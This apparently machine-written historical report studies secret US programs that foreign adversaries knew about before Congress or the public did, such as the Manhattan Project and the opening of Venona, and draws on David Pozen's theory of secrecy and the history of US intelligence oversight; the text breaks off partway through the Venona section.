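# Secret programs known to foreign adversaries but hidden from their own publics and legislatures

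## What it means for a secret to be better known abroad than at home

Stalin's intelligence services had reports on the effort to build an atomic bomb years before anyone briefed Harry Truman about it. Truman was a United States senator for most of those years, and he got his first full account in April 1945, after he had become President.

Governments usually justify keeping a program secret by the need to hide it from a rival. In several well-documented American cases, however, the rival knew more about the program than at least some people at home who had a claim to know. The cases are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; Venona, the US Army's decoding of Soviet intelligence cables; the flights of the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union; the bombing of Cambodia during the Vietnam War; the early reconnaissance satellites; and Ivy Bells, a tap on a Soviet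 military cable on the seabed. This report uses "asymmetric ignorance" for cases in which overseers or the public know less about a program than the adversary does.

### Who knows, and what they know

A secret of this kind involves four parties. The operators are the officials, officers and contractors who run the program and decide who hears about it. The overseers are the people at home with legal authority to fund, check or stop it, which means legislators and their committees, as well as senior officials whom the operators have left out. The public is everyone else at home. The adversary is the rival state that the program targets or that the operators want to hide it from. A wartime ally counts as an adversary if the operators treat it as a future rival, as American officials treated the Soviet Union.

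None of these is a single mind. "Congress knew" often turns out to mean that three or four members of Congress knew.

The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), developed a scale for such differences. He started from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's work on secrets in private dealings such as contracts. Scheppele called a secret deep when the person it is kept from doesn't know there is anything to find out, and shallow when that person knows that someone is withholding something but not what it is. Pozen argued that this two-way division fits governments badly, because the same state secret can be deep for most citizens and shallow for some officials at the same time. He proposed measuring depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

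Pozen's scale concerns the community at home. A foreign service's knowledge doesn't by itself make a secret shallower for citizens, so a program that Moscow understood in detail could be as deep, in his sense, as one that nobody abroad suspected. He also thinks the comparison with the adversary matters, because citizens usually have a better claim to information about a secret policy than its foreign targets do, since the government acts in the citizens' name and spends their taxes. Under asymmetric ignorance, the foreign targets have the information despite their weaker claim to it.

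A party can know four things about a secret program: that it exists, what it is for, how it works, and how far it has got. It can know one of these without the others. People who live beside a test range know that something exists there but may have no idea what. A foreign physicist may know how a weapon would work without knowing that anyone is building it. In his *Chairman's Foreword* to the 1997 report of a federal commission on government secrecy, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan observed that scientific secrets rarely last, because someone else gets on to the idea. A rival can therefore work out how a program's technology works without spying, and still not know that the program exists.

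Whether someone knows that a secret exists depends on how specifically the secret is described, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. His example is the atomic bomb. Hardly anyone could have been surprised that a country at war was developing new weapons, but hardly any layman could have guessed that the weapon was nuclear. A fair comparison between an adversary and a legislature has to use the same description for both. Otherwise, it can create a false asymmetry by crediting the adversary with knowing the vague version and faulting the legislature for missing the precise one.

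### Dating a knowledge lag

The knowledge lag is the time between when the adversary learns something about a program and when a given domestic group learns it.

Suppose a government begins in year 0 to lay microphones on the seabed to track a neighbour's submarines. In year 1 a clerk sells the neighbour a list of contracts, from which it learns that some undersea installation exists. In year 2 the neighbour's navy works out the purpose by watching where the cable ships go. In year 3 officials tell the chairman of one legislative committee what the system is for and how much of it is finished. The neighbour does not learn how much is finished until year 5. A newspaper reports the system's existence and purpose in year 7. Nobody outside the program understands how the system works until year 12, when the government confirms the story and publishes the design and construction history.

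| Level of knowledge | Neighbour learns | Chairman learns | Public learns | Chairman's lag | Public's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 7 | 2 years | 6 years |
| What it is for | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 7 | 1 year | 5 years |
| How it works | Year 12 | Year 12 | Year 12 | None | None |
| How far it has got | Year 5 | Year 3 | Year 12 | −2 years | 7 years |

This one program therefore has eight lags. The chairman is behind the neighbour on two levels, even with it on one and ahead of it on one. The claim that the neighbour knew before the legislature did is right about the program's existence and purpose but wrong about its progress. The other members of the chairman's committee would need a separate column, which would probably look more like the public's.

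In practice, it can be hard to date when an adversary learned a secret. A foreign service can hold a report for a year before anyone there believes it, and whether to count from delivery or belief is a matter of judgement. Evidence of what the adversary knew also tends to come from the adversary. Moynihan complained that historians had to consult archives in Moscow to find out what had happened in Washington, and he pointed out that someone could have planted forgeries in those archives.

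The timing of the public's lag behind a foreign adversary matters as well as its length. Pozen puts weight on whether people learn of a plan while they can still affect it. A two-month lag that spans the decision to drop a bomb may matter more than a ten-year lag over the design of a camera.

### Ignorance and lack of official acknowledgement

Official acknowledgement is a government's public confirmation of a program, as distinct from rumours, leaks or foreign accusations. It often comes long after the public has learned of the program. In the seabed example, the public learns of the system in year 7, but the government does not admit it until year 12.

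In year 4 of the story, the neighbour publicly accuses the government of bugging the seabed, and the government denies it. Most people at home probably believe the denial, since the accuser is a hostile state with reason to lie. They can hardly be said to know about the program, but they now know there is a question about it, which they didn't in year 3. A journalist can pursue that question and a legislator can put it to a minister. Pozen reports a similar argument from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, that citizens who know a secret exists can at least challenge its keepers. But the denial also does harm, because people who had no belief about the seabed now have a false one on their own government's word.

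The extreme case is what Pozen calls an open secret, which everyone knows a great deal about but the government never confirms. His example is the Soviet Union under Stalin, where people knew that certain acts could send them to a labour camp, though the government published no list of those acts. This silence still helped the Communist Party because nobody could openly examine a list that did not officially exist.

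American law makes a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), a guide for members of Congress, separates two terms that are often confused. In a covert action, the government intends its role in influencing events abroad to be neither apparent nor "acknowledged publicly". In a clandestine activity, it hides the activity as well. A covert action can therefore be front-page news and remain covert, as long as nobody can tell who is behind it and no official admits it.

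### How an adversary finds out

Adversaries learn of secret programs by four main routes, and the route has a lot to do with which level of knowledge they reach.

Spies can deliver any of the four levels, because a well-placed person can copy drawings and progress reports. Operators try to limit the damage by compartmentation, giving each person only the part of the secret their work requires. This helps less against several spies in different compartments than against one. It also leaves many people inside the program, and most of those who nominally supervise them, unable to say what the whole program is for.

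Sensors that observe from outside, such as radars, cameras and listening antennas, are good at showing that something exists, where it is and how often it happens, but they reveal little about who ordered it or what comes next.

Adversaries learn of some secret programs by being their targets. People under a bombing raid know about it as soon as it starts, and their government soon hears. This is the fastest way for an adversary to find out and the hardest for operators to prevent, because the program cannot work without affecting the people it is supposedly secret from. The target mostly learns that the program exists and what its effects are, and may not learn who authorised the raid or under what legal justification.

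The last way a foreign service can learn of a secret program is through publicly available traces, such as contracts, job advertisements, unusual purchases of some material, or a group of scientists who stop publishing. Overseers and citizens could in principle read these just as easily, but the foreign service pays people to read them and already suspects that there is something to look for.

There is a real argument for keeping overseers in the dark. As more people learn a secret, Pozen notes, more people might leak it, and outsiders have more messages from which to piece it together. Each legislator who is briefed therefore gives the adversary another chance to learn it. The argument is much weaker for any part of the secret the adversary already knows, but the operators may not know what the adversary has learned. Moynihan described espionage this way, as presumed secrets passing to adversaries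 "unknown to us". Operators who don't realize that a rival has penetrated a program may be acting in good faith when they withhold it from a committee to protect it, which puts them in a different position from operators who know the rival is watching and withhold it anyway.

### How the US Congress oversees secret programs

Congress has two holds on a secret program: it votes the money, and it can demand an account of what the money buys.

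A legislature's control of funding is a weaker check on secret programs than it looks, because those running the programs have often placed the money inside the larger budgets of other departments, where most members vote for it without seeing it. When the predecessor of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sought its first budget in 1947, its funds were hidden in the budgets of the State, War and Navy Departments. The chairman of the House Appropriations Committee complained afterwards that he had had to deal with too many people in Congress, 26 in all, to get the money through.

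The second hold barely existed before the mid-1970s. A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees handled the CIA through small subcommittees, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's met once in 1951. According to observers' accounts summarised by the Congressional Research Service, briefings on sensitive matters were oral and often cursory, and went to committee chairmen, senior minority-party members and one or two staff. The director of the CIA often spoke to a chairman alone and left no record, which is one reason it is hard to tell when overseers in those years learned what they knew. Many of the members involved liked this arrangement. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee for most of the 1950s and 1960s, held that the CIA was the one agency whose work Congress had to take partly on faith.

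Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment in 1974, after discovering CIA activities in Chile and Southeast Asia that it had not heard about. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), the amendment was the first statutory basis for overseeing covert action. It barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert action unless the President sent Congress a "finding", a statement of why the action was important to national security. In 1975, temporary committees led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike investigated past abuses. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so in 1977. A 1980 law required the intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities that had not yet begun.

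Under an exception in the same law, the President may limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress added the exception after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980, which President Carter had not disclosed to either committee beforehand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), the Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, suggested that a future President who feared leaks could tell a smaller group, so that at least somebody in Congress would know.

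Defenders of that notice say that the eight can take their objections straight to the President and can work to cut off the money. Critics reply that people who are not allowed to take notes or consult a lawyer or their own committee colleagues cannot judge what they have heard. The critics seem right about technical or legally doubtful programs, where a legislator most needs help. Neither the eight nor the full committees can veto a covert action. The CIA can usually start one with money from a reserve fund without asking Congress first, although it must ask Congress each year to refill the fund.

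American law lets the President restrict a finding to eight legislators. Since 2010, the President has had to open a restricted finding to all members of the two committees after 180 days or explain why it must stay restricted.

Intelligence collection, such as photographing or wiretapping a rival, is not legally covert action, and by custom officials tell only the four leaders of the intelligence committees about the most sensitive collection. Military operations are reported instead to the armed services and appropriations committees, often after the fact. The Manhattan Project, Venona, the U-2 flights, the Cambodian bombing, the first reconnaissance satellites and Ivy Bells all began before Hughes-Ryan, when hardly any of this oversight system existed.

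### The selection problem

These six programs are on the list because the adversary knew about them, so they cannot show how often secrecy fails. Suppose a rival learned of ten secret programs, six of them before the legislature did. A history of those six would read the same whether the government had run twelve secret programs or a thousand. But the rival would have learned of most of the programs in the first case and only 1 percent in the second, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to trust secrecy.

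Several kinds of cases are missing. Some programs presumably stayed hidden from the rival while a committee knew all about them, which is how the system is supposed to work. Others stayed hidden from both. Programs that are still secret cannot be listed, and programs that a rival never noticed leave no trace in its archives to compare with the record at home. Failures of secrecy are also easier to study than successes, because a shot-down aircraft or a spy trial leads to hearings, testimony and eventually declassified files.

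These six cases can show that a foreign adversary sometimes knows more about a secret program than the public or legislature at home, even when its operators guarded it with great care. They can also show how the adversary learned more and who at home knew less. Estimating how often this happens would require a list of secret programs compiled without regard to who found out about them, and no government has published one.

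## The Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1945

In 1942 the US Army took over work on an atomic bomb from civilian scientists. The effort, called the Manhattan Project, had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, a plant at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon. General Leslie Groves ran the project, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson represented it to the President and Congress.

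Groves and Stimson were hiding the project from America's enemies, Germany and Japan, and also from the Soviet Union, its ally against Germany. Moscow's first information about the project came from Britain, which was a partner in the work.

### What Moscow learned

In the spring of 1940 the British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to study whether a nuclear weapon was possible. The committee concluded in the summer of 1941 that it was, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the subject through British officials' discussions of the committee's report, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. The likely source was John Cairncross, a Soviet spy and private secretary to Lord Hankey, an official with access to some of those discussions.

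The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates the first report to September 1941, and a similar one from another British spy, Donald Maclean, to about the same time. But Cairncross denied in 1993 that he had passed on the information, while one historian of intelligence thinks he may have done so as early as October 1940.

These reports described a British study and Anglo-American talk of a bomb. Moscow knew in September 1941 that two governments were taking the idea seriously, but it could not have known about the Manhattan Project, because the Army organisation that built the bomb did not exist for almost another year.

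Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, became suspicious without help from spies. He noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly almost stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of atoms that a bomb would depend on, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. The silence was a security measure. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* recounts that a committee formed in April 1940 had persuaded most American scientists to withhold papers on the subject.

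Stalin began a small bomb program in late 1942 or early 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who read the intelligence on the foreign work from 1943. By 1944 he had a good idea of its size. Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, told Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the concentration of scientific and engineering effort abroad was on a scale new in the history of science. He called the Soviet Union's position "completely unsatisfactory" and pleaded for more support. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports for three years by then, but Stalin's government either only half believed them or could not spare the resources to act on them while fighting a war on its own territory.

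According to the Nuclear Museum, Moscow's best information about the American project still came from Britain for a couple of years, because the British and American governments had partly merged their programs and exchanged results. Soviet officers in the United States had less success at first. In February 1943 American counterintelligence officers learned that the Soviets were trying to reach physicists at the radiation laboratory in Berkeley, California. The Americans put the physicists under surveillance and had some of them drafted so that the Army could post them elsewhere. In 1944 the project dismissed another Berkeley scientist and several employees of its Chicago laboratory for the same reason.

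Other Soviet sources went unnoticed. A source whom Soviet intelligence called QUANTUM, still unidentified, passed on information about one method of enriching uranium in the summer of 1943. A physicist code-named MAR, who had begun supplying information earlier that year, moved to Hanford in October. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried out. Soviet intelligence tried to find him in order to recruit him, but failed.

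The most valuable spies were at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had been informing on the British work since late 1941, arrived there with a group of British scientists. His Soviet handlers lost touch with him in early 1944 and had to find out where he had gone. Theodore Hall, another physicist, volunteered to spy in November 1944. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of the three knew that the other two were spying. Fuchs and Hall both supplied technical information about the bomb, and Hall's was useful partly because it confirmed what Fuchs had sent. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over what he knew in February 1945 after several visits to the Chicago laboratory.

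By 1943 at the latest, Moscow knew that the project existed and what it was for, the first two of the four levels of knowledge. By the spring of 1945 it also knew a good deal about the third level, how the bomb worked. It had some knowledge of the fourth, how far the work had progressed, as Stalin appears to have known by July that a first test was close.

### What Congress and two Vice Presidents learned

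Henry Wallace, Roosevelt's Vice President until January 1945, learned of the project before Moscow did. According to the Atomic Archive's *Bush Reports to Roosevelt*, officials briefed him on uranium research in July 1941. On 9 October he was present when Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime science office, told Roosevelt what the British had concluded. Wallace then joined the small group that advised the President on the bomb. Roosevelt left out Truman, Wallace's successor, though accounts sometimes imply that he excluded the vice presidency itself.

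Congress heard nothing at first, because Groves drew on existing War Department funds instead of asking it for money. A Senate committee on waste and corruption in defence contracts, chaired by Truman, then a senator from Missouri, nearly found the project anyway. In June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, for what became Hanford. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Groves had Stimson telephone Truman on 17 June to ask him to leave the site out of his investigations, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for whatever was going on there.

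The project was now what Pozen calls a shallow secret for Truman, who knew that the War Department was hiding something large near Pasco but not what it was.

By 1944 the project needed more money than the War Department could find by itself. Stimson went to the Capitol with Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to see the three leaders of the House of Representatives: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes Groves's later account of the meeting. Stimson went through the spending so far, the money still needed, the construction program and a rough schedule. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into war strategy, and Bush explained the science and what the weapon might do. Groves wrote that the three leaders approved without reservation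 and said nobody needed to explain anything further to the Appropriations Committee.

They also agreed on how to get the money approved. Groves's side would tell Rayburn in advance where in the bill it had put the request. Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin, and the three would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had looked into the request and that nobody should question it.

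Four senators heard about the bomb at a separate meeting: Alben Barkley and Wallace White, the majority and minority leaders, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members of the subcommittee that handled military spending. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who researched the episode, describes the meeting in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Stimson was upset that Marshall could not come, because he knew how much the general impressed legislators. One senator got a telephone invitation an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he had never heard the word "fission" before that day.

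Congress then authorised $800 million for the bomb in 1944 under the heading "expediting production", a phrase that would not have stood out in a wartime military budget. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found one senator's objection to an unrelated provision but no real debate about what was in the bill.

Members of Congress below the leadership were told much less. The War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, written by Stimson's under secretary, Robert Patterson, on 25 February 1945, describes what they had heard. Patterson and Marshall had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House appropriations subcommittee in closed, off-the-record sessions. Two weeks before writing the memorandum, Patterson had told another subcommittee that the project was of the most secret character and had cost $1.2 billion so far, then declined to answer several further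 questions. The subcommittee's members did not object.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, did object. Engel inspected military sites for waste, at his own expense according to Thomas's memoirs. He realised something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. Patterson had talked him out of a visit in early 1944. On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves met Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, in Taber's office. Patterson assured them that reputable scientists and companies stood behind the project, but said he did not know what it was. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

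Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. He also suggested that congressional leaders choose a few discreet members to visit the main sites. Roosevelt approved a trip to Oak Ridge for Engel and a handful of colleagues but died before it took place, and Truman had to approve it again. Groves wrote afterwards that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought and advises some caution about Groves's account.

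Truman became President on 12 April 1945 and first heard briefly about the bomb that day. On 24 April Stimson asked to see him about a highly secret matter (*Letter from Secretary of War Henry Stimson to President Harry S. Truman*, 1945). The next day Stimson and Groves briefed him on the project's history, its current state and the timetable for testing and using the bomb.

### Seven legislators or eight

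Accounts of the 1944 briefings disagree about how many members of Congress knew. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum he sent Stimson two days before Truman was briefed, Groves (1945) named seven members whom Roosevelt had allowed officials to tell. Pry lists the same seven. The introduction to the Statecraft interview gives the number as eight. Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and "one of the seven" at another, and neither she nor her interviewer names an eighth.

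Seven is the better figure for members of Congress whom the project's leaders formally told about an atomic bomb. Many more knew that the War Department was spending a fortune on something secret. They included Truman from June 1943, the members of two House subcommittees, and any appropriators whom Rayburn asked not to raise questions. Many others probably knew too, because about 120,000 people worked on the project and some wrote to their representatives. Patterson reported much private discussion among members and "growing restlessness and impatience" at learning nothing officially.

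### The lags

Set side by side, the two sequences look like this.

| Date | Moscow | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | | Wallace hears about uranium research |
| September 1941 | First reports arrive from Britain | |
| April 1942 | Flerov warns Stalin | |
| February 1943 | Soviet officers are seeking sources at Berkeley | |
| June 1943 | | Truman drops his inquiry at Stimson's request |
| Early 1944 | Soviet handlers lose touch with Fuchs | Three House leaders hear about the bomb |
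| Later in 1944 | Hall volunteers at Los Alamos | Congress votes $800 million |
| February 1945 | May hands over what he knows | Engel threatens an investigation |
| April 1945 | | Truman hears about the bomb |
| August 1945 | | The public hears about the bomb |

Two of the dates needed to calculate the lags are uncertain. Patterson wrote in February 1945 that Stimson had spoken to the House leaders "a year or so ago", so February 1944 is a fair estimate of when he did. The date Moscow learned the secret is harder to choose because it depends on how the secret is defined. The usual date, September 1941, is right if the secret is that Britain and the United States were seriously considering an atomic bomb. If the secret is that the Americans had a project under way to build one, the first firm date is February 1943, when Soviet officers were already looking for sources inside it, though they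 may well have known some months earlier.

| Group | Learned of the bomb | Lag from September 1941 | Lag from February 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House leaders | About February 1944 | 29 months | 12 months |
| Truman | April 1945 | 43 months | 26 months |
| The public | August 1945 | 47 months | 30 months |

The lags are long from either starting date, but the later date cuts the House leaders' lag by more than half, so the claim that "Stalin knew two years before Congress" is weaker than it sounds. Wallace's lag is negative because he knew of the project about two months before Moscow's earliest likely report.

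These figures cover the project's existence and purpose. Moscow knew far more than anyone in Congress about how the bomb worked, since Bush gave the leaders only an outline of the science. The public got an official technical account, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, and according to Pry it helped the Soviet program as well. The House leaders may have known more than Moscow about the project's progress for a while. In early 1944 they had a budget and a schedule from the people running the project, while Moscow had lost contact with Fuchs and had not yet heard from Hall.

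### How far the secrecy failed

The project's secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany and Japan, and neither country ever got a spy inside it. The Department of Energy reports that physicists in Germany heard rumours and suspected that Britain or the United States was working on a bomb, and that rumours also reached Japan, but neither country learned more.

This success makes the treatment of Congress easier to defend. A legislator who talked too freely in 1943 might have revealed a great deal to Berlin, though little that Moscow didn't already know. The risk was real even among the seven. Rayburn later told a historian that he had seen one of them talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside, found out that he now knew about the money, and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

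The project had many smaller lapses. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its number from the project's official history, now declassified. The number counts investigations into unauthorised disclosures, and there is no reason to think that each disclosure gave a secret to a foreign power. The National Counterintelligence Center found that in most such cases an employee had been careless or had not known the rules. These investigations did not expose any of the most important spies during the war.

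Project officials thought they had dealt with the spies. A page of the same official history, highlighted by Aftergood (2014) in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, records the view that prompt action in each case had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Aftergood dates the history to 1944, which looks too early for this part of it. According to The Black Vault's *Manhattan District History, Written Circa Late 1940s* (2020), Groves only commissioned the history in late 1944. Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reproduces a newspaper report that dates the Army's secret account of the project's security to December 1945. If that account is the security volume of the same history, as seems likely, then four months after the bombs fell officials still believed they had kept the Soviet Union out.

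Project leaders assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would sooner or later learn that the work existed. In an April 1945 memorandum, Groves told Stimson that the Russians had been trying to get detailed information through their diplomats and spies since early 1943, and that Army intelligence and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had "carefully watched" these efforts. The leaders therefore knew that the Soviets were aware of the project, but they underestimated how much else the Soviets knew because they thought they had caught most of the spies.

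Part of the secrecy towards Congress therefore rested on an honest mistake about what the Soviets knew. When Patterson refused to describe the bomb to Engel, he could not have known that three people at Los Alamos were describing it to Moscow. American codebreakers identified most of them only later, through Venona. The refusal to confirm that an important weapons project existed at all is harder to excuse as a precaution against the Soviet Union, because Groves had assumed for two years that the Soviets knew that much. Keeping the project secret from Germany and Japan was still a reason to refuse.

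The mistake also affected American forecasts. Houghton found that intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders had agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage saved the Soviet program at least 12 to 18 months. Without the spies, a delay of 12 to 18 months would have moved the test to 1950 or early 1951, still two years or more before the Americans expected it. Spying explains some of the error, and the rest came from underrating Soviet scientists and industry.

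### Potsdam

Truman met Stalin in July 1945 at Potsdam, outside Berlin. The Americans had tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, the day before the conference opened, and they had to decide whether to tell Stalin. Gordin's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* traces the argument. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, wanted to say nothing. Stimson thought silence followed by the sudden use of the bomb could damage trust among the three allies. Winston Churchill, the British Prime Minister, had opposed telling Stalin but changed his mind after the test because he thought the news might help in negotiations.

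On the evening of 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin during a break, leaving his interpreter behind to seem casual, and told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without mentioning that it was atomic. By most accounts, Stalin answered that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Nobody made a record at the time, and the later accounts conflict. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, remembered taking part in the conversation, but no one else remembered him being there.

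The Americans watching from across the room thought Stalin might not have understood. Byrnes expected him to ask questions the next day and was surprised when he didn't. But Marshal Georgii Zhukov, who was in the Soviet delegation, recalled that Stalin told Molotov the same evening that they needed to talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Molotov told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, "You Americans can keep a secret when you want to." Harriman thought he saw a smirk. He concluded, rightly in Gordin's view, that the bomb had been no secret to Stalin, that Stalin must have known a first test was near, and that only its success could have been news.

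By then Truman had a full account of his own program, but he did not know what Stalin knew about it. He still didn't in 1959, when he told an interviewer that Stalin had known no more about the bomb than "the man in the moon". The lags do not measure this kind of ignorance. The men who briefed Truman in 1945 could not have corrected it, because they did not know what Stalin knew either.

### What earlier knowledge could have changed

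The seven legislators knew the secret long enough to act on it. The House leaders knew for about 18 months before Hiroshima, and as far as we know, they used that time to find money and quiet colleagues. This is weak evidence of what they thought, because they deliberately wrote down as little as possible, and much of the story comes from Groves, who had good reason to remember them as enthusiastic. Still, nothing suggests any of them asked where or how the Army would use the bomb.

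Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, notes on his blog Nuclear Secrecy that the papers Roosevelt approved in 1941 and 1942 covered the plants, the research and the likely force of the explosion but did not settle what the weapon was for. Fear of a German bomb drove the project at first, but Makhijani finds fragmentary evidence that senior planners were already discussing a Japanese target in May 1943, and in 1944 American intelligence discovered that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. A legislator who knew all this could have asked whether the reason for the project had changed, and who had decided that it should. Engel and Truman asked about waste and land purchases, which were their committees' responsibility and all they could see from outside the project.

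In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a private note that they might use a bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration", and that Japan should be warned that the bombing would continue until it surrendered. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the note, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. If even one congressional committee chairman had known of the note, he could have told Truman about it.

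Truman's ignorance is the most likely to have mattered. If Stimson had told him the truth in June 1943, Truman would have had 22 months to think about the bomb before he became responsible for it. Instead, he had 103 days between his full briefing and the bombing of Hiroshima, while he was new to the presidency and the war in Europe was ending.

Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, published in December 2025, gives a reason to doubt that an earlier briefing would have been enough. He argues that Truman understood that Hiroshima was a city, not a military base, only after the bomb had destroyed it, and that Truman had no warning that the Army would drop a second one. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that his reasoning started with a journal entry Truman wrote at Potsdam after he and Stimson had talked about sparing Kyoto. Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely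 military one", with soldiers and sailors as the target and not women and children. Wellerstein thinks Truman was recording what he believed they had decided, whereas historians have tended to read the entry as Truman deceiving himself or posterity.

The Department of Energy gives the usual account, that Truman approved the directive of 25 July, which named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as possible targets. Wellerstein has found no evidence from the time that Truman saw it, and suspects that historians have assumed he did because a President surely would have. His reading of the journal entry is persuasive because it takes the words at face value and explains why Truman wrote them when he did. His claim about the directive is weaker because it depends on the absence of a document, and he grants that the record has gaps and that his conclusions are interpretations.

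If he is right even about Hiroshima, Truman had reached all four levels of knowledge by the end of April but still misunderstood the most important point, which was what the people running the project meant to do with the bomb. Even after Stimson briefed him again on 6 June, Truman lacked a clear picture of their plans and seems not to have realized it. An earlier briefing like the one the House leaders got, heavy on cost and schedule, would not have fixed that. But Truman had built his reputation in the Senate by questioning military officials about their plans, and with 22 months instead of 103 days he would have had a much better chance of asking what was at the target.

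## Venona, 1943 to 1995

American codebreakers traced two of the Los Alamos spies, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass, by reading wartime telegrams from Soviet intelligence officers in New York to Moscow. The program ran from February 1943 to 1980, and historians call it by its last code name, Venona. Within two years of its start, a Soviet agent was working in the codebreakers' office. The US government did not publicly confirm the program until 1995, and historians still disagree about whether anyone told President Truman about it.

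### How the cables became readable

The US Army had been collecting Soviet diplomatic telegrams since 1939 but could not read them. In 1943 Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence put a small team to work on them at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia. Clarke was worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler, and the team was not looking for spies.

*Venona* (Benson and Warner 1996) describes the Soviet cipher system. A clerk replaced each word or phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook. He then took random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet held only by the sender and the receiver, and added them to the code numbers digit by digit. If clerks use each page of the pad only once, an eavesdropper learns nothing from the result, even with the codebook.

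In early 1942, for unknown reasons, the Soviet centre that made the pads printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into different booklets. Two clerks in different offices could then use the same random digits without knowing it. For example, if one clerk adds 4717 to the code number 0950, digit by digit without carrying, he sends 4667. If another adds 4717 to 3120 in the same way, he sends 7837. Subtracting the second result from the first, digit by digit without borrowing, gives 7830, which is also the difference between 0950 and 3120. The random digits cancel out, and a codebreaker then has to work out the two code numbers from their difference.

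More than half the telegrams dealt with trade, mostly American war supplies for the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1943, Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs of the duplicate pages in these trade messages. A year later his colleagues matched hundreds of pages from the trade messages to a second set, which turned out to belong to the intelligence service later called the KGB. The linguist Meredith Gardner then worked out the KGB's codebook without seeing a copy. In December 1946 he read part of a 1944 message listing scientists working on the atomic bomb.

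The codebreakers eventually read parts of about 2,900 messages sent between 1940 and 1948. Soviet clerks had used most of the duplicate one-time pad pages by the end of 1944, so Venona's codebreakers worked largely on a fixed stock of old telegrams.

### Weisband and Philby

Moscow got its first warning in the spring of 1944, when Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. The codebreakers had made little progress by then, and Currie was probably repeating an overoptimistic rumour. On 1 May the KGB changed the way its clerks marked where in the one-time pad a message began, and the new method made Arlington Hall's job easier.

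William Weisband was a much better source. He was a Russian speaker who had handled at least one KGB agent in California before joining the Army's codebreakers. He began work in the Russian section in about January 1945, according to *The Venona Breakthrough*, part of an internal history by the National Security Agency, which inherited the program in 1952. He advised on language and could go anywhere in the section. Gardner remembered him watching as the list of atomic scientists emerged.

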